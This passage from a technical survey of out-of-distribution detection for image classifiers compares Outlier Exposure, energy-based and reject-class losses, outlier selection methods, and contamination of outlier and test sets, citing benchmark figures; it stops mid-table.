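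Hendrycks and colleagues ran the published code for this method and then fine-tuned the resulting classifier on real outliers. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 was 32.3% with ordinary training, 37.3% with the GAN and 11.8% after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 66.6%, 66.2% and 49.0%. The GAN raised the AUROC by about two points on both datasets, but fine-tuning on real outliers raised it by another eight or nine.

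The comparison is less favourable to the GAN than the original experiments. Lee and colleagues tuned a separate network for each kind of unknown image, whereas here a single network with default settings was tested on all of them. The newer test is closer to real use, where nobody knows in advance which unknown objects will turn up. The comparison also reflects the image generators of 2018, and how to choose outliers has since become a research topic.

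### Calibration on a mixture of known and unknown images

Calibration tests normally contain only images from known classes, meaning those the classifier was trained on. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used equal numbers of known and unknown images and counted every prediction on an unknown image as wrong. Even a classifier that labels all the known images correctly is then right on only half the test images, so it needs low confidence on the unknown images to be well calibrated.

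Temperature scaling on held-out known images does not prepare a classifier for a mixture of known and outlier images. Among networks scaled this way, Outlier Exposure reduced the RMS calibration error on the mixture from 19.4% to 9.3% for CIFAR-10, from 14.7% to 8.2% for CIFAR-100, and from 22.3% to 4.8% for SVHN. These figures combine both kinds of image, so they do not show whether calibration on known images alone got better or worse.

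A ten-class network's confidence can never fall below 10%, even though it has no chance of being right about an image from none of those classes. The researchers therefore rescaled the confidence scores so that 10% became 0% and 100% stayed the same.

rescaled confidence = (confidence − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

With ten classes, rescaling changes a confidence of 10% to zero and 55% to 50%. It lowered the error on the CIFAR-10 mixture from 9.3% to 6.7% with Outlier Exposure, but only from 19.4% to 17.8% without it, because an ordinary network rarely gives unknown images a confidence near the minimum.

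### Changing the loss

Later methods still train on outliers but give the network a different objective for them. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) applies the loss to the energy score, S = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), instead of the probabilities. The loss pushes S above a threshold a for known images and below a lower threshold b for outliers.

penalty for a known image = max(0, a − S)²

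penalty for an outlier = max(0, S − b)²

With a = 23 and b = 5, a known image with a score of 20 has a penalty of 9, and an outlier with a score of 7 has a penalty of 4. Training also uses ordinary cross-entropy on known images.

An outlier can have a low loss under one method and a high loss under the other. If its logits are (10, 10, 10), the probabilities are equal and the Outlier Exposure loss is at its minimum, but the energy score is 11.1 and the energy loss penalizes it. If the logits are (2, −3, −3), the score is only about 2 and the energy loss is zero, although the network has 99% confidence in one class. A developer who trains with the energy loss therefore also has to use the energy score to detect outliers.

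On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that a classifier fine-tuned with their loss accepted 3.3% of unknown images at the cut-off that accepts 95% of known ones, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure. This way of measuring FPR95 reverses the 2018 convention, so neither figure is comparable with the 9.5% in the table above.

Another option is a reject class, an extra output that the network learns to choose for outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this in 2018 and found it less effective than uniform targets. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example of how a reject class can fail. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers in the reject class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

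A reject class can also work almost perfectly. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a pretrained ResNet-18 to recognize healthy apple leaves and four leaf diseases, with 1,600 varied ImageNet-style photographs as outliers. The reject class separated the leaves from cars, textures and flowers with an AUROC of at least 99.9%. It probably worked so well because all the known images are apple leaves, so the network can learn the simple rule that anything else belongs in the reject class. A network can't learn such a simple rule for telling keyboards and porcupines from everything else, especially when it trains on only two kinds of outlier.

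*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019) also controls the network's confidence on known images. To avoid overconfident predictions, it adds a term that keeps the average confidence close to the network's accuracy on its training images.

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ · (A − average confidence on known images)² + λ₂ · Σ |1/K − pₖ| over outliers

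The last term replaces the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution with the sum of the distances between each predicted probability and 1/K. For the teapot prediction (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the sum is 0.467 + 0.233 + 0.233 = 0.933.

By the 2018 convention, the FPR95 fell from 9.5% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 28.9% on CIFAR-100. The new loss may not account for all of the improvement, because Papadopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned for 15 and 30 epochs, whereas the 2018 Outlier Exposure figures come from ten epochs of fine-tuning. The new method also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.7% to 73.1%. Without the confidence term, accuracy fell to 71.3%, so that term recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

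*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the uniform target with the network's own prediction, softened by a temperature that the network learns during training. A uniform target discards the information that a school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat. At a temperature of 2, a prediction of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives a target of (0.59, 0.21, 0.21), which pulls the prediction in the same direction as a uniform target but less than half as strongly. A very high temperature gives the uniform target.

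Wan and colleagues report lower FPR95 than Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-category ImageNet subset. Most reductions were about two percentage points. On CIFAR-100, the reduction was 9.1 points for easy unknown images but only 0.6 for those similar to the known classes, where the relations between categories should matter most.

### A common theory

Many of these losses estimate the same quantities. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) worked out what each method would predict if training minimized its loss perfectly. The central quantity is q, the probability that an image comes from the known set rather than the outlier set.

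q = d(known) / (d(known) + λ · d(outlier))

Here d(known) and d(outlier) are the densities of images like this one in the known and outlier sets. The odds in favour of the known set are d(known) to λ · d(outlier). If the odds are three to one, q is 75%.

The Outlier Exposure loss pulls the prediction for an image towards the true class probabilities with weight q and towards the uniform distribution with weight 1 − q. The loss is lowest when the prediction is the weighted average of the two.

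pₖ = q · P(class k, if the image is known) + (1 − q) / K

Suppose q is 75% and the image, if known, has a 90% probability of being a dog and a 5% probability each of being a cat or a horse. The ideal prediction is then about 76% for "dog" (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 / 3) and about 12% for each of the others.

The same reasoning applies to the energy loss, whose two squared penalties pull the score towards a with weight q and towards b with weight 1 − q. The ideal score is q · a + (1 − q) · b, which ranks images in the same order as q. With a reject class, the probability assigned to that class estimates 1 − q directly. A developer can instead use the highest probability among the known classes as the score. This equals q · m, where m is the highest class probability if the image is known.

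With Outlier Exposure, the confidence is q · (m − 1/K) + 1/K, so it too depends on m and can rank images differently from q. For example, a ten-class classifier might be given an image of a half-hidden pet that is clearly a known animal but could be a cat or a dog (q = 90%, m = 50%), and one of a fox that looks very like a dog (q = 50%, m = 95%). The pet is more familiar according to q, but Outlier Exposure gives it a confidence of 46% and the fox 52.5%, so it ranks the fox as more familiar.

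If the unknown images encountered in deployment come from the same source as the training outliers, q alone gives the best possible ranking of images. If they come from elsewhere, an estimate of q may be wrong, and Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that the class probabilities then provide useful extra evidence.

They tested the theory on Wide ResNets, with varied photographs from the OpenImages collection as outliers. "Unknown accepted" in the table is the share of unknown images that pass as known when the cut-off is set to accept 95% of known images. The last row is for a network with a separate output that estimates q, where that estimate is combined with the network's class probabilities.

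| Training and score | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Unknown accepted | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Unknown accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence | 95.2% | 53.0% | 77.2% | 67.6% |
| Outlier Exposure, confidence | 95.1% | 15.2% | 77.2% | 35.0% |
| Energy loss, energy score | 94.1% | 18.6% | 73.5% | 35.9% |
| Reject class, its own output | 95.2% | 18.8% | 77.6% | 31.1% |
| Reject class, highest known class | 95.2% | 16.5% | 77.6% | 33.3% |
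| Separate output for q, combined | 95.3% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 33.0% |

The differences between the losses are small compared with the improvement over ordinary training, and the losses' ranking changes between datasets. This casts doubt on the clear wins that papers report for new losses, including the energy loss. The energy row is slightly less comparable than the others because that network had only ten epochs of fine-tuning with outliers. In Shah's tests on apple leaves, the energy loss did beat Outlier Exposure on flowers, with an AUROC of 95.2% against 82.6%, but Shah tested only one small network and did a limited search for good settings.

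The averages again hide poor detection when the known and unknown objects are similar. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the unknown set, the ordinary network accepted 80.6% of the unknown images, Outlier Exposure accepted 84.6%, and the reject class's own output, which uses only q, accepted 93.9%. Training on outliers therefore made detection worse. A likely reason is that both CIFAR sets come from the same web collection, so a network that has learned to tell CIFAR-style pictures from OpenImages ones will accept both as known.

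Training one network on both tasks also helps. With separate networks for q and for the class probabilities, the combined score failed to flag 21.4% of unknown images on CIFAR-10, compared with about 16% when the tasks shared all layers but the last.

### The cost on shifted images

Li and colleagues object to using a classifier to detect outliers at all. A classifier learns features that separate the known classes, and an unknown object may have the same features. When they trained a ResNet-18 on planes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of only 53.7%. Low confidence also doesn't prove that an image is an outlier, because a good classifier should be unsure how to label an ImageNet photograph that shows objects from two known classes.

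They think Outlier Exposure does not solve this problem, because the features that separate known images from one set of outliers may not separate them from other unknown images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without Outlier Exposure, using a standard benchmark's outlier set and three random seeds. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most sets of unknown objects, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

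The larger problem was that Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy under distribution shift, by more than 10% on CIFAR-10-C and on two other collections with CIFAR-10's categories, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Accuracy on ordinary test images also fell. Li and colleagues attribute this to training the network to be uncertain about a large and varied set of images, some of which can resemble a dog in fog.

The theory of Bitterwolf and colleagues suggests that the loss of accuracy is not inevitable. The ideal prediction adds the same amount, (1 − q) / K, to every class, so the most probable class stays the same however small q is, but its lead shrinks as q falls. If q is 5% for the foggy dog and the other figures are as in the earlier example, the ideal probabilities are about 36% for "dog" and 32% for each of the others. A small error in a real network is enough to change the predicted class.

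Other experiments found little or no loss of accuracy on unshifted images. In the 2018 paper, fine-tuning with outliers raised the CIFAR-10 error from 5.16% to 5.27%, and training with them from the start lowered it to 4.26%. Shah measured a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 93.4% without outliers and 93.6% with them. The loss on ordinary images in the 2025 experiment therefore depends on the set-up. These results do not address the objection about shifted images. The PixMix tests are more relevant to it, since in those tests Outlier Exposure left the error on corrupted images roughly unchanged.

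Training settings may explain some of the disagreement. Shah found that a high λ combined with a high learning rate made predictions collapse towards uniform even on known images. On about 8,500 leaf photographs, training with outliers from the start, which worked best in 2018, did not converge reliably, but fine-tuning a trained classifier at a low learning rate did.

### When the cost matters

Defenders of detection reply that a classifier should not try to label every shifted image. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes shifts ranging from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and argues that the system should flag an image and discard the prediction when the shift makes predictions unreliable. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that classifiers would ideally remain accurate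 under shift, but that detecting shift is useful because their performance does decline.

This reply is convincing only for systems that can act on a warning. If a doctor reviews every flagged scan, low confidence on a blurred scan takes some of the doctor's time, but a wrong label does no harm because nobody uses it. Low confidence doesn't help a camera that has to name an object at once, so the loss of accuracy brings no benefit. Li and colleagues say that developers have to choose between the two goals, and that correct answers on mildly shifted images are more useful than warnings in many applications.

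Whether Outlier Exposure is worth using also depends on how common shifted images and unknown objects are. Suppose that, of 10,000 images, 1,000 are shifted and 100 show unknown objects. If Outlier Exposure lowers accuracy on the shifted images by ten percentage points, the classifier mislabels 100 more of them. If it cuts the share of unknown objects accepted from 53% to 15%, as in the CIFAR-10 test above, the classifier accepts 38 fewer. Outlier Exposure is worth using here only if accepting an unknown object does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as mislabelling a shifted image. With 100 shifted images and 1,000 unknown objects, the classifier would mislabel ten more shifted images and accept 380 fewer unknown objects.

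Developers can partly avoid this choice. PixMix came within a point of Outlier Exposure's average detection score on CIFAR-100 while greatly reducing errors on corrupted images. SCONE, a 2023 method that Shah describes but did not test, adds shifted images of known classes to the outlier training and uses a margin to keep the network from rejecting them.

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and estimate q with a second network trained on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried this with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and the combination accepted 16.0% of unknown images, the same share as the jointly trained network. The ordinary classifier still assigns the labels, so its accuracy on shifted images cannot change. But the system has to run two networks, and the second may still flag a foggy image of a dog as unknown.

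## Which outlier images to train on

In Outlier Exposure, the choice of outlier images can matter more than the exact loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared several losses on CIFAR-100 and found that the share of unknown images accepted, at the cut-off that accepts 95% of known ones, varied by only about five percentage points. *DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) kept the Outlier Exposure loss but changed the outlier collection, and the share fell from 47% to 10%.

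### Variety, number and closeness

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues tried making outliers by adding noise to the known images, which doesn't require a separate image collection. The classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other unknown images.

Real photographs worked much better, and the classifier did not need many of them. The main experiments often used roughly 800,000 images, about 1% of a web collection of 80 million. Cutting the number to 50,000 made almost no difference.

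To test the effect of variety, the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 of the CIFAR-100 categories. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged images that are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown images that the detector flags. The AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. Their tests had one unknown image for every five known ones, so random guessing would score about 17%.

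The AUPR was 78.5% with 10 outlier categories, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Adding more categories barely helped. In the main experiments, the CIFAR-10 classifier scored 59.2% when trained without outliers and 90.5% when trained with the web images.

Each CIFAR-100 category has 500 training images, so adding categories may also have added images. But using all of CIFAR-10 as the outlier set, with 50,000 images in only ten categories, hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. Variety therefore seems to matter more than the number of images, at least once there are tens of thousands.

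It also helps if the outliers resemble the known images. In experiments with text, Hendrycks and colleagues got much better detection after reformatting the outliers to look more like the known text. Without this change, the network could tell the two apart by a superficial cue and learn little else. The same could happen with images if, for example, all the outliers were sharper than the known photographs.

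### 80 Million Tiny Images and its withdrawal

The web collection in these experiments was 80 Million Tiny Images, which became the standard source of outliers for CIFAR classifiers. Its creators at MIT and New York University copied more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and automatically downloaded pictures for each noun from search engines, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*. The dataset contained 79.3 million images of 32 by 32 pixels.

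Both CIFAR sets came from this collection, so its other images were convenient outliers that had the same size and general look as the known images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images themselves, but the rest probably included many other pictures of the same kinds of object.

In 2020, Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane documented racist and misogynistic labels and offensive pictures in the collection. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 million tiny images data set* mentions nearly 2,000 images labelled with a racial slur, as well as photographs taken up women's skirts without consent. The creators apologized, took the collection offline permanently and asked researchers to delete their copies. They said in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) that manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of all offensive content because the images were too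 many and too small.

Outlier Exposure does not use the labels of its outlier images, so a classifier trained with it would not have learned the slurs in those labels, but it would still have been trained on the offensive pictures.

### Results with the replacements

Many researchers switched to 300K Random Images, a cleaned subset that Hendrycks and colleagues had released. Because it comes from the withdrawn collection, using it is hard to reconcile with the creators' request to delete all copies. Others chose new sources, such as OpenImages or a shrunken version of ImageNet called ImageNet-RC.

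For plain Outlier Exposure, the subset seems to work about as well as the full collection. Chen, Li and colleagues (*ATOM*, 2020) trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with the full collection, and it accepted 49.2% of unknown images. Jiang and colleagues measured 47.1% with the subset, using a similar network and the same six test sets. Their figures for each test set show far better results with shrunken ImageNet.

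| Unknown images | Accepted, 300,000 web images | Accepted, shrunken ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 42.6% | 19.7% |
| Textures | 57.0% | 8.8% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 54.7% | 30.9% |
| Scenes (LSUN, cropped) | 34.1% | 0.6% |
| Scenes (LSUN, resized) | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 48.6% | 0.0% |
| Average | 47.1% | 10.0% |

The zeros are suspicious because a network trained on shrunken ImageNet photographs may have learned to recognize traces of resizing, a superficial cue of the kind Hendrycks and colleagues described. Zhang and colleagues left the resized LSUN images out of their benchmark because obvious artefacts make them trivial to detect. Without the last two test sets, the average still falls from 47% to 15%, so traces of resizing cannot explain most of the gain.

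The source of the outlier images probably matters more than their number, as the 2018 results also suggest. Jiang and colleagues blame the small size of the 300,000-image set for the weaker results, but their own data make this doubtful. In another experiment, with ten ImageNet categories as the known classes, using a quarter of the outliers raised the share accepted from 23.8% to just 26.1%.

OpenImages helped mainly with unknown images that look very different from CIFAR. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on it and tested on pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, among other sets. With ordinary training, their CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 47.9% of house numbers and 53.4% of the Tiny Images pictures. Outlier training lowered these rates to 9.6% and 42.3%. Their CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 77.4% of the Tiny Images pictures with or without outlier training.

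### Hard outliers and varied ones

A network often learns little from a random outlier. A classifier for dogs, cats and horses may already have low confidence on an image of a teapot, but it may classify a fox as a dog with high confidence. ATOM therefore searches for harder outliers while it trains a network with a reject class.

1. Before each pass through the training set, the program draws 400,000 random candidates from the outlier collection.
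2. The current network gives each candidate a probability of belonging to the reject class.
3. The program sorts the candidates from the lowest probability to the highest, skips some at the start of the list and keeps the next 100,000.
4. It trains on these, and changes some of them with an adversarial attack that makes them look more like known images.

The program skips the 50,000 hardest candidates for CIFAR-10 and the 200,000 hardest for CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues chose these numbers using separate validation images. One possible reason for skipping the hardest candidates is that they include pictures of known classes. Using only the easiest quarter made detection worse.

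ATOM accepted 1.7% of unaltered unknown images as known for CIFAR-10 and 32.3% for CIFAR-100, compared with 3.7% and 49.2% for Outlier Exposure. The gap was much larger when an attacker altered the unknown images to look known. For CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure accepted 99.9% of these altered images and ATOM accepted 20.6%. Replacing ATOM's mined outliers with random ones raised its share by about 24 points, and removing adversarial training raised it by about 79 points.

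Mining hard outliers is less reliable when the unknown images are not adversarially attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues earlier found that giving hard outliers more weight improved detection of the hardest unknown images but slightly weakened detection of noise. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the hardest outliers tend to be similar. When they sorted outliers into six groups by their features, mining selected nearly twice as many from one group as from another.

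Their method, DOS (diverse outlier sampling), selects outliers that are both hard and varied. At each training step, it sorts a pool of candidates into 64 groups by their features and takes the hardest from each group. Before grouping, it scales every candidate's features to the same length so that images with large feature values don't dominate. For a classifier of dogs, cats and horses, choosing outliers by hardness alone might select mostly foxes and wolves, while DOS would also select the hardest teapot and the hardest building.

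The table gives the share of unknown images that CIFAR-100 classifiers accepted. All of them used a reject class and no adversarial training.

| Choice of outliers | 300,000 web images | Shrunken ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.9% | 7.6% |
| Hardest | 50.2% | 8.0% |
| Hardest from each group (DOS) | 24.4% | 3.2% |

With the web images, choosing the hardest outliers worked less well than choosing them at random. DOS was clearly better than both and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 75.5% compared with 75.6% for ordinary training. Grouping the candidates took about 12% of the training time. But changing the image collection lowered the share for random outliers by 32 points, about twice the reduction from DOS, so a developer should look for a better collection before refining the selection method.

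### Synthetic outliers

A developer without a suitable collection of outlier images can make outliers from the known classes. VOS, a method from 2022, fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and draws points from its sparse outer region, so the outliers lie close to the known classes. The network learns to treat these points, which are lists of feature values rather than images, as unknown.

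So far, real outliers have usually worked better than synthetic ones. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Lei, Ji and Liu, 2025) compared VOS with ATOL, which generates whole images, and with Outlier Exposure on the 300,000 web images. The first row gives results for the energy score after ordinary training.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unknown accepted | CIFAR-100, unknown accepted |
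|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 41.2% | 72.6% |
| VOS | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| ATOL | 12.9% | 64.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 4.3% | 46.5% |

Results on 200 ImageNet categories are more mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that NPOS, another method that synthesizes features, had a higher AUROC than Outlier Exposure on easy unknown images (94.5% vs. 89.0%) but a lower one on hard images (79.4% vs. 84.8%). NPOS also trains the network without the usual final layer, so its synthetic outliers may not be the reason it did better on easy images.

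### Known-class images among the outliers

A large outlier collection almost inevitably contains some pictures of known classes. When Zhang and colleagues built an outlier set for CIFAR from 800 ImageNet categories, they removed 203 related to the CIFAR categories.

Outlier Exposure penalizes the network for recognizing these pictures. Suppose a photograph of a dog is among the outliers and the network correctly predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for dog, cat and horse. The outlier loss is 3.08, and its gradient for the "dog" logit is 0.98 − 0.33 = 0.65. For a teapot with the prediction (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the loss is 1.17 and the gradient is 0.17. The outlier loss therefore pushes the "dog" logit down more strongly for the correctly classified dog than for the teapot, while the labelled dogs in the same training step push it up.

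The theory of Bitterwolf and colleagues gives the ideal compromise. Suppose a share s of the outliers shows known classes and the other outliers look nothing like them. A clear picture of a dog then has this probability of coming from the known set, where λ is the weight of the outlier loss:

q = 1 / (1 + λ · s)

With λ = 0.5 and s = 30%, q is about 87%, and a ten-class network would ideally be 88% confident on the dog image and 10% confident on a teapot image. The dog would still rank as more familiar, so in theory detection need not get worse. In practice it does, possibly because networks memorize the labelled dogs and become unsure about all other dogs.

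Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured the damage by mixing CIFAR training images into the 300,000 web images. Their own method, TaylorOE, changes the outlier loss, which averages −ln p over the classes. This logarithm equals an infinite sum:

−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)² / 2 + (1 − p)³ / 3 + …

TaylorOE keeps only the first terms. (The paper prints factorials in the denominators, but those terms would not add up to −ln p.) For a class with a probability of 0.0001, the full penalty is 9.2, but the first 30 terms total only 4.0. The shortened penalty levels off as the probability approaches zero, so an image that the network classifies with near certainty has almost no effect on training.

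| Known-class share of outliers | CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10, TaylorOE | CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-100, TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 50.1% | 41.5% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 4.5% | 50.5% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 57.8% | 42.8% |
| 90% | 16.8% | 8.7% | 78.0% | 50.9% |
| 95% | 28.1% | 11.4% | 82.3% | 61.3% |

These figures are again the shares of unknown images accepted. Without outlier training, the shares were 33.4% for CIFAR-10 and 74.7% for CIFAR-100, so on CIFAR-100 Outlier Exposure was worse than no outlier training when 90% of the outliers showed known classes. When only 10% did, the results hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, TaylorOE also did much better than Outlier Exposure when none of the outliers showed known classes, so its advantage there does not come only from ignoring known-class images.

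Lei and colleagues found more damage even when known images made up a smaller share of the outliers. They used CIFAR-10 as the known set and CIFAR-100 images as outliers, and replaced up to half of the outliers with CIFAR-10 images. With 30% replaced, Outlier Exposure accepted 37.7% of unknown images, compared with 18.0% for clean outliers and 47.4% for no outliers. Accuracy also fell, from 92.2% with clean outliers to 89.0% with 30% replaced and 88.0% with 50% replaced. The damage was probably greater partly because the network cannot separate the two CIFAR sets by general appearance. The two studies also differed in how they scored images and mixed outliers.

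Lei and colleagues' remedy, MVOL, replaces the uniform target with the network's own probabilities, each capped at a small value. With a cap of 0.1, the targets for the dog above are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, and the gradient for "dog" is 0.02, less than the 0.05 for the teapot. At a share of 30%, MVOL accepted 20.7% of unknown images and kept accuracy at 91.2%.

These remedies conflict with the search for hard outliers. If the network is confident that an outlier is a dog, the picture may show a fox, which would be a valuable example, or a real dog, which should not be in the outlier set. Confidence alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases, and TaylorOE reduces the influence of both. Fukuda and Aizawa suspect that this is why their loss did not consistently benefit from a method that generates hard outliers.

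### Outlier training on ImageNet

Finding clean outliers is harder for a classifier with 1,000 varied categories. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier training on the full ImageNet-1K, both because they could hardly find outliers that did not overlap with the unknown test images and because no outlier training method had yet succeeded at that scale. Instead, they used 200 ImageNet categories as the known classes and the other 800 as outliers. The table compares the AUROC of ordinary training and Outlier Exposure on this task and on CIFAR, where the outliers were ImageNet categories unrelated to CIFAR.

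| Known classes | Hard unknown, ordinary | Hard unknown, Outlier Exposure | Easy unknown, ordinary | Easy unknown, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| 200 ImageNet categories | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

On the ImageNet categories, Outlier Exposure improved detection of hard unknown images by 1.5 points but worsened detection of easy ones by about one point, and classification accuracy fell from 86.4% to 85.8%. The ASH detector reached 93.9% on the easy images without training on outliers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier training helps mainly when the unknown images resemble the outliers. This fits the large gain on hard images for CIFAR-100, since some of those images come from ImageNet, as the outliers do. It does not explain the gain of more than five points on easy images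 for CIFAR-10.

Jiang and colleagues had better results with larger images, but they used only ten ImageNet categories as known and the other 990 as outliers. The best detector without outliers accepted 31.4% of unknown images, Outlier Exposure 23.8% and DOS 20.7%. Outliers also helped when they fine-tuned CLIP's pretrained vision transformer on the ten categories. The best detector without outliers then accepted 9.5% of unknown images, Outlier Exposure 4.1% and DOS 3.4%.

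Nearly all of ImageNet can serve as outliers for a classifier with ten known categories, but outliers are harder to find for one with 1,000, because many ordinary photographs contain something it is supposed to recognize. Success on a smaller subset of categories is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on the full 1,000. Even in 2026, Wan and colleagues tested their modified Outlier Exposure loss on a 200-category subset.

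## Unknown-object test sets that contain known objects

Known objects appear in test sets as well as in outlier collections. They distort the test score because accepting any image counts as an error, even if the image shows a known class. In their 2023 paper introducing NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues audited the image sets that researchers use to test detectors for ImageNet-1K classifiers. In three of the sets, more than half of the supposedly unknown images showed a known class.

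### Overlap by category and overlap by accident

The audit treated an image as unknown only if it showed no object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background.

Overlap by category occurs when a whole category of the test set matches a known class or forms part of one. Places, a set of scene photographs, has a "hayfield" category, and ImageNet has a "hay" class. The largest group in Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, is fungi, which mostly coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom" class.

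Accidental overlap occurs when a picture from an unknown category also shows a known object. A picture of the sky may include a plane, and a picture of a table knife may include a plate. In Textures, a set of photographs sorted by pattern, many of the "striped" pictures show zebras.

Comparing category names identifies only some of the overlap between known classes and test sets of unknown objects. Several test sets consist of ImageNet-21K categories that are not among the 1,000 known classes. Both sets of categories come from WordNet, which arranges concepts in a tree, but some overlaps do not appear in the tree. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any breed, although its pictures mostly show German shepherds. Category names also don't reveal known objects that happen to appear in images of other categories. After other researchers removed four categories from Textures,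 such as "honeycombed", because they matched ImageNet classes, 20.0% of the remaining images still showed a known class.

### The score of a perfect detector

The audit measured error as the share of unknown images that a detector accepts as known when its cut-off is set to accept 95% of known images. If a share p of the test set shows known classes, the measured error is the average of the detector's acceptance rates on those images and on the truly unknown ones, weighted by p and 1 − p.

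measured error = p · a + (1 − p) · f

Here a is the share of the stray known images that the detector accepts, and f is the share of truly unknown images that it accepts. A perfect detector has f = 0. If the stray images are no harder to recognize than ordinary known ones, the cut-off makes a equal to 0.95, so its measured error is 0.95p. For Places, that is 0.95 × 59.5% = 56.5%.

The table gives the share of images in each test set that contain known objects, and the score a perfect detector would get as a result. Bitterwolf and colleagues found these shares by checking about 400 random images per set, leaving out unclear cases. SSB-easy and SSB-hard contain ImageNet-21K categories at different distances from the known classes. ImageNet-O contains images that a ResNet-50 had confidently mistaken for known classes.

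| Test set | Share showing a known class | Error of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 50.7% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% |

With 400 images, the larger shares are uncertain by about five percentage points either way, which does not change the picture.

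AUROC suffers too. A stray known image is as likely to rank above an ordinary known image as below it, so it contributes 50%.

measured AUROC = p · 50% + (1 − p) · true AUROC

On SSB-hard, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 79%, and a true five-point difference between two detectors would be measured as about three points. Some of the hard unknown images in Zhang and colleagues' augmentation tests came from SSB-hard, so the small differences they measured may understate the real ones.

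### Why better networks lose more

When an unknown-object test set contains known objects, a network that recognizes more of them accepts more of those images, and each acceptance is scored as an error. Suppose half of the images in a test set show known classes. Network A accepts 95% of those images and 10% of the truly unknown ones. Network B accepts 60% of the known ones and 30% of the unknown ones, so it is worse on both groups. The measured error is 52.5% for A and 45% for B, so B appears to be the better detector.

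Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox (a large bat) with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognized the oranges, a known class, with high confidence, and the test counted this as an error. A ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was below the cut-off, so the test counted this as a correct rejection.

The example also shows why accidental overlap is harder to judge than overlap by category. A hayfield image clearly contains hay, but someone interested in unfamiliar animals would want the system to flag the flying fox even if the image also contains oranges. Neither flagging that image as unknown nor classifying it as oranges is clearly wrong, so it is fairest to leave such images out of the test.

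### Error after cleaning

Removing the known images cut the measured error by about two-thirds in a test by Bitterwolf and colleagues. They used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K with a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary. The detector accepted 198 of 400 images from the Species dataset as known, an error of 49.5% if all 400 were unknown. But 228 of the images showed known classes, including 170 of the 198 it had accepted. It had wrongly accepted only 28 of the 172 unknown images, or 16.3%.

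Cleaning also made differences between detectors visible. On Places, the same network had nearly equal errors with the Mahalanobis detector (58.3%) and the maximum probability (59.5%). On the cleaned images, the errors were 32.0% and 39.9%.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with EVA-02, a stronger transformer. The table gives the lowest error among 21 detectors on each full set and on the sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned.

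| Test set | Full set | Cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|
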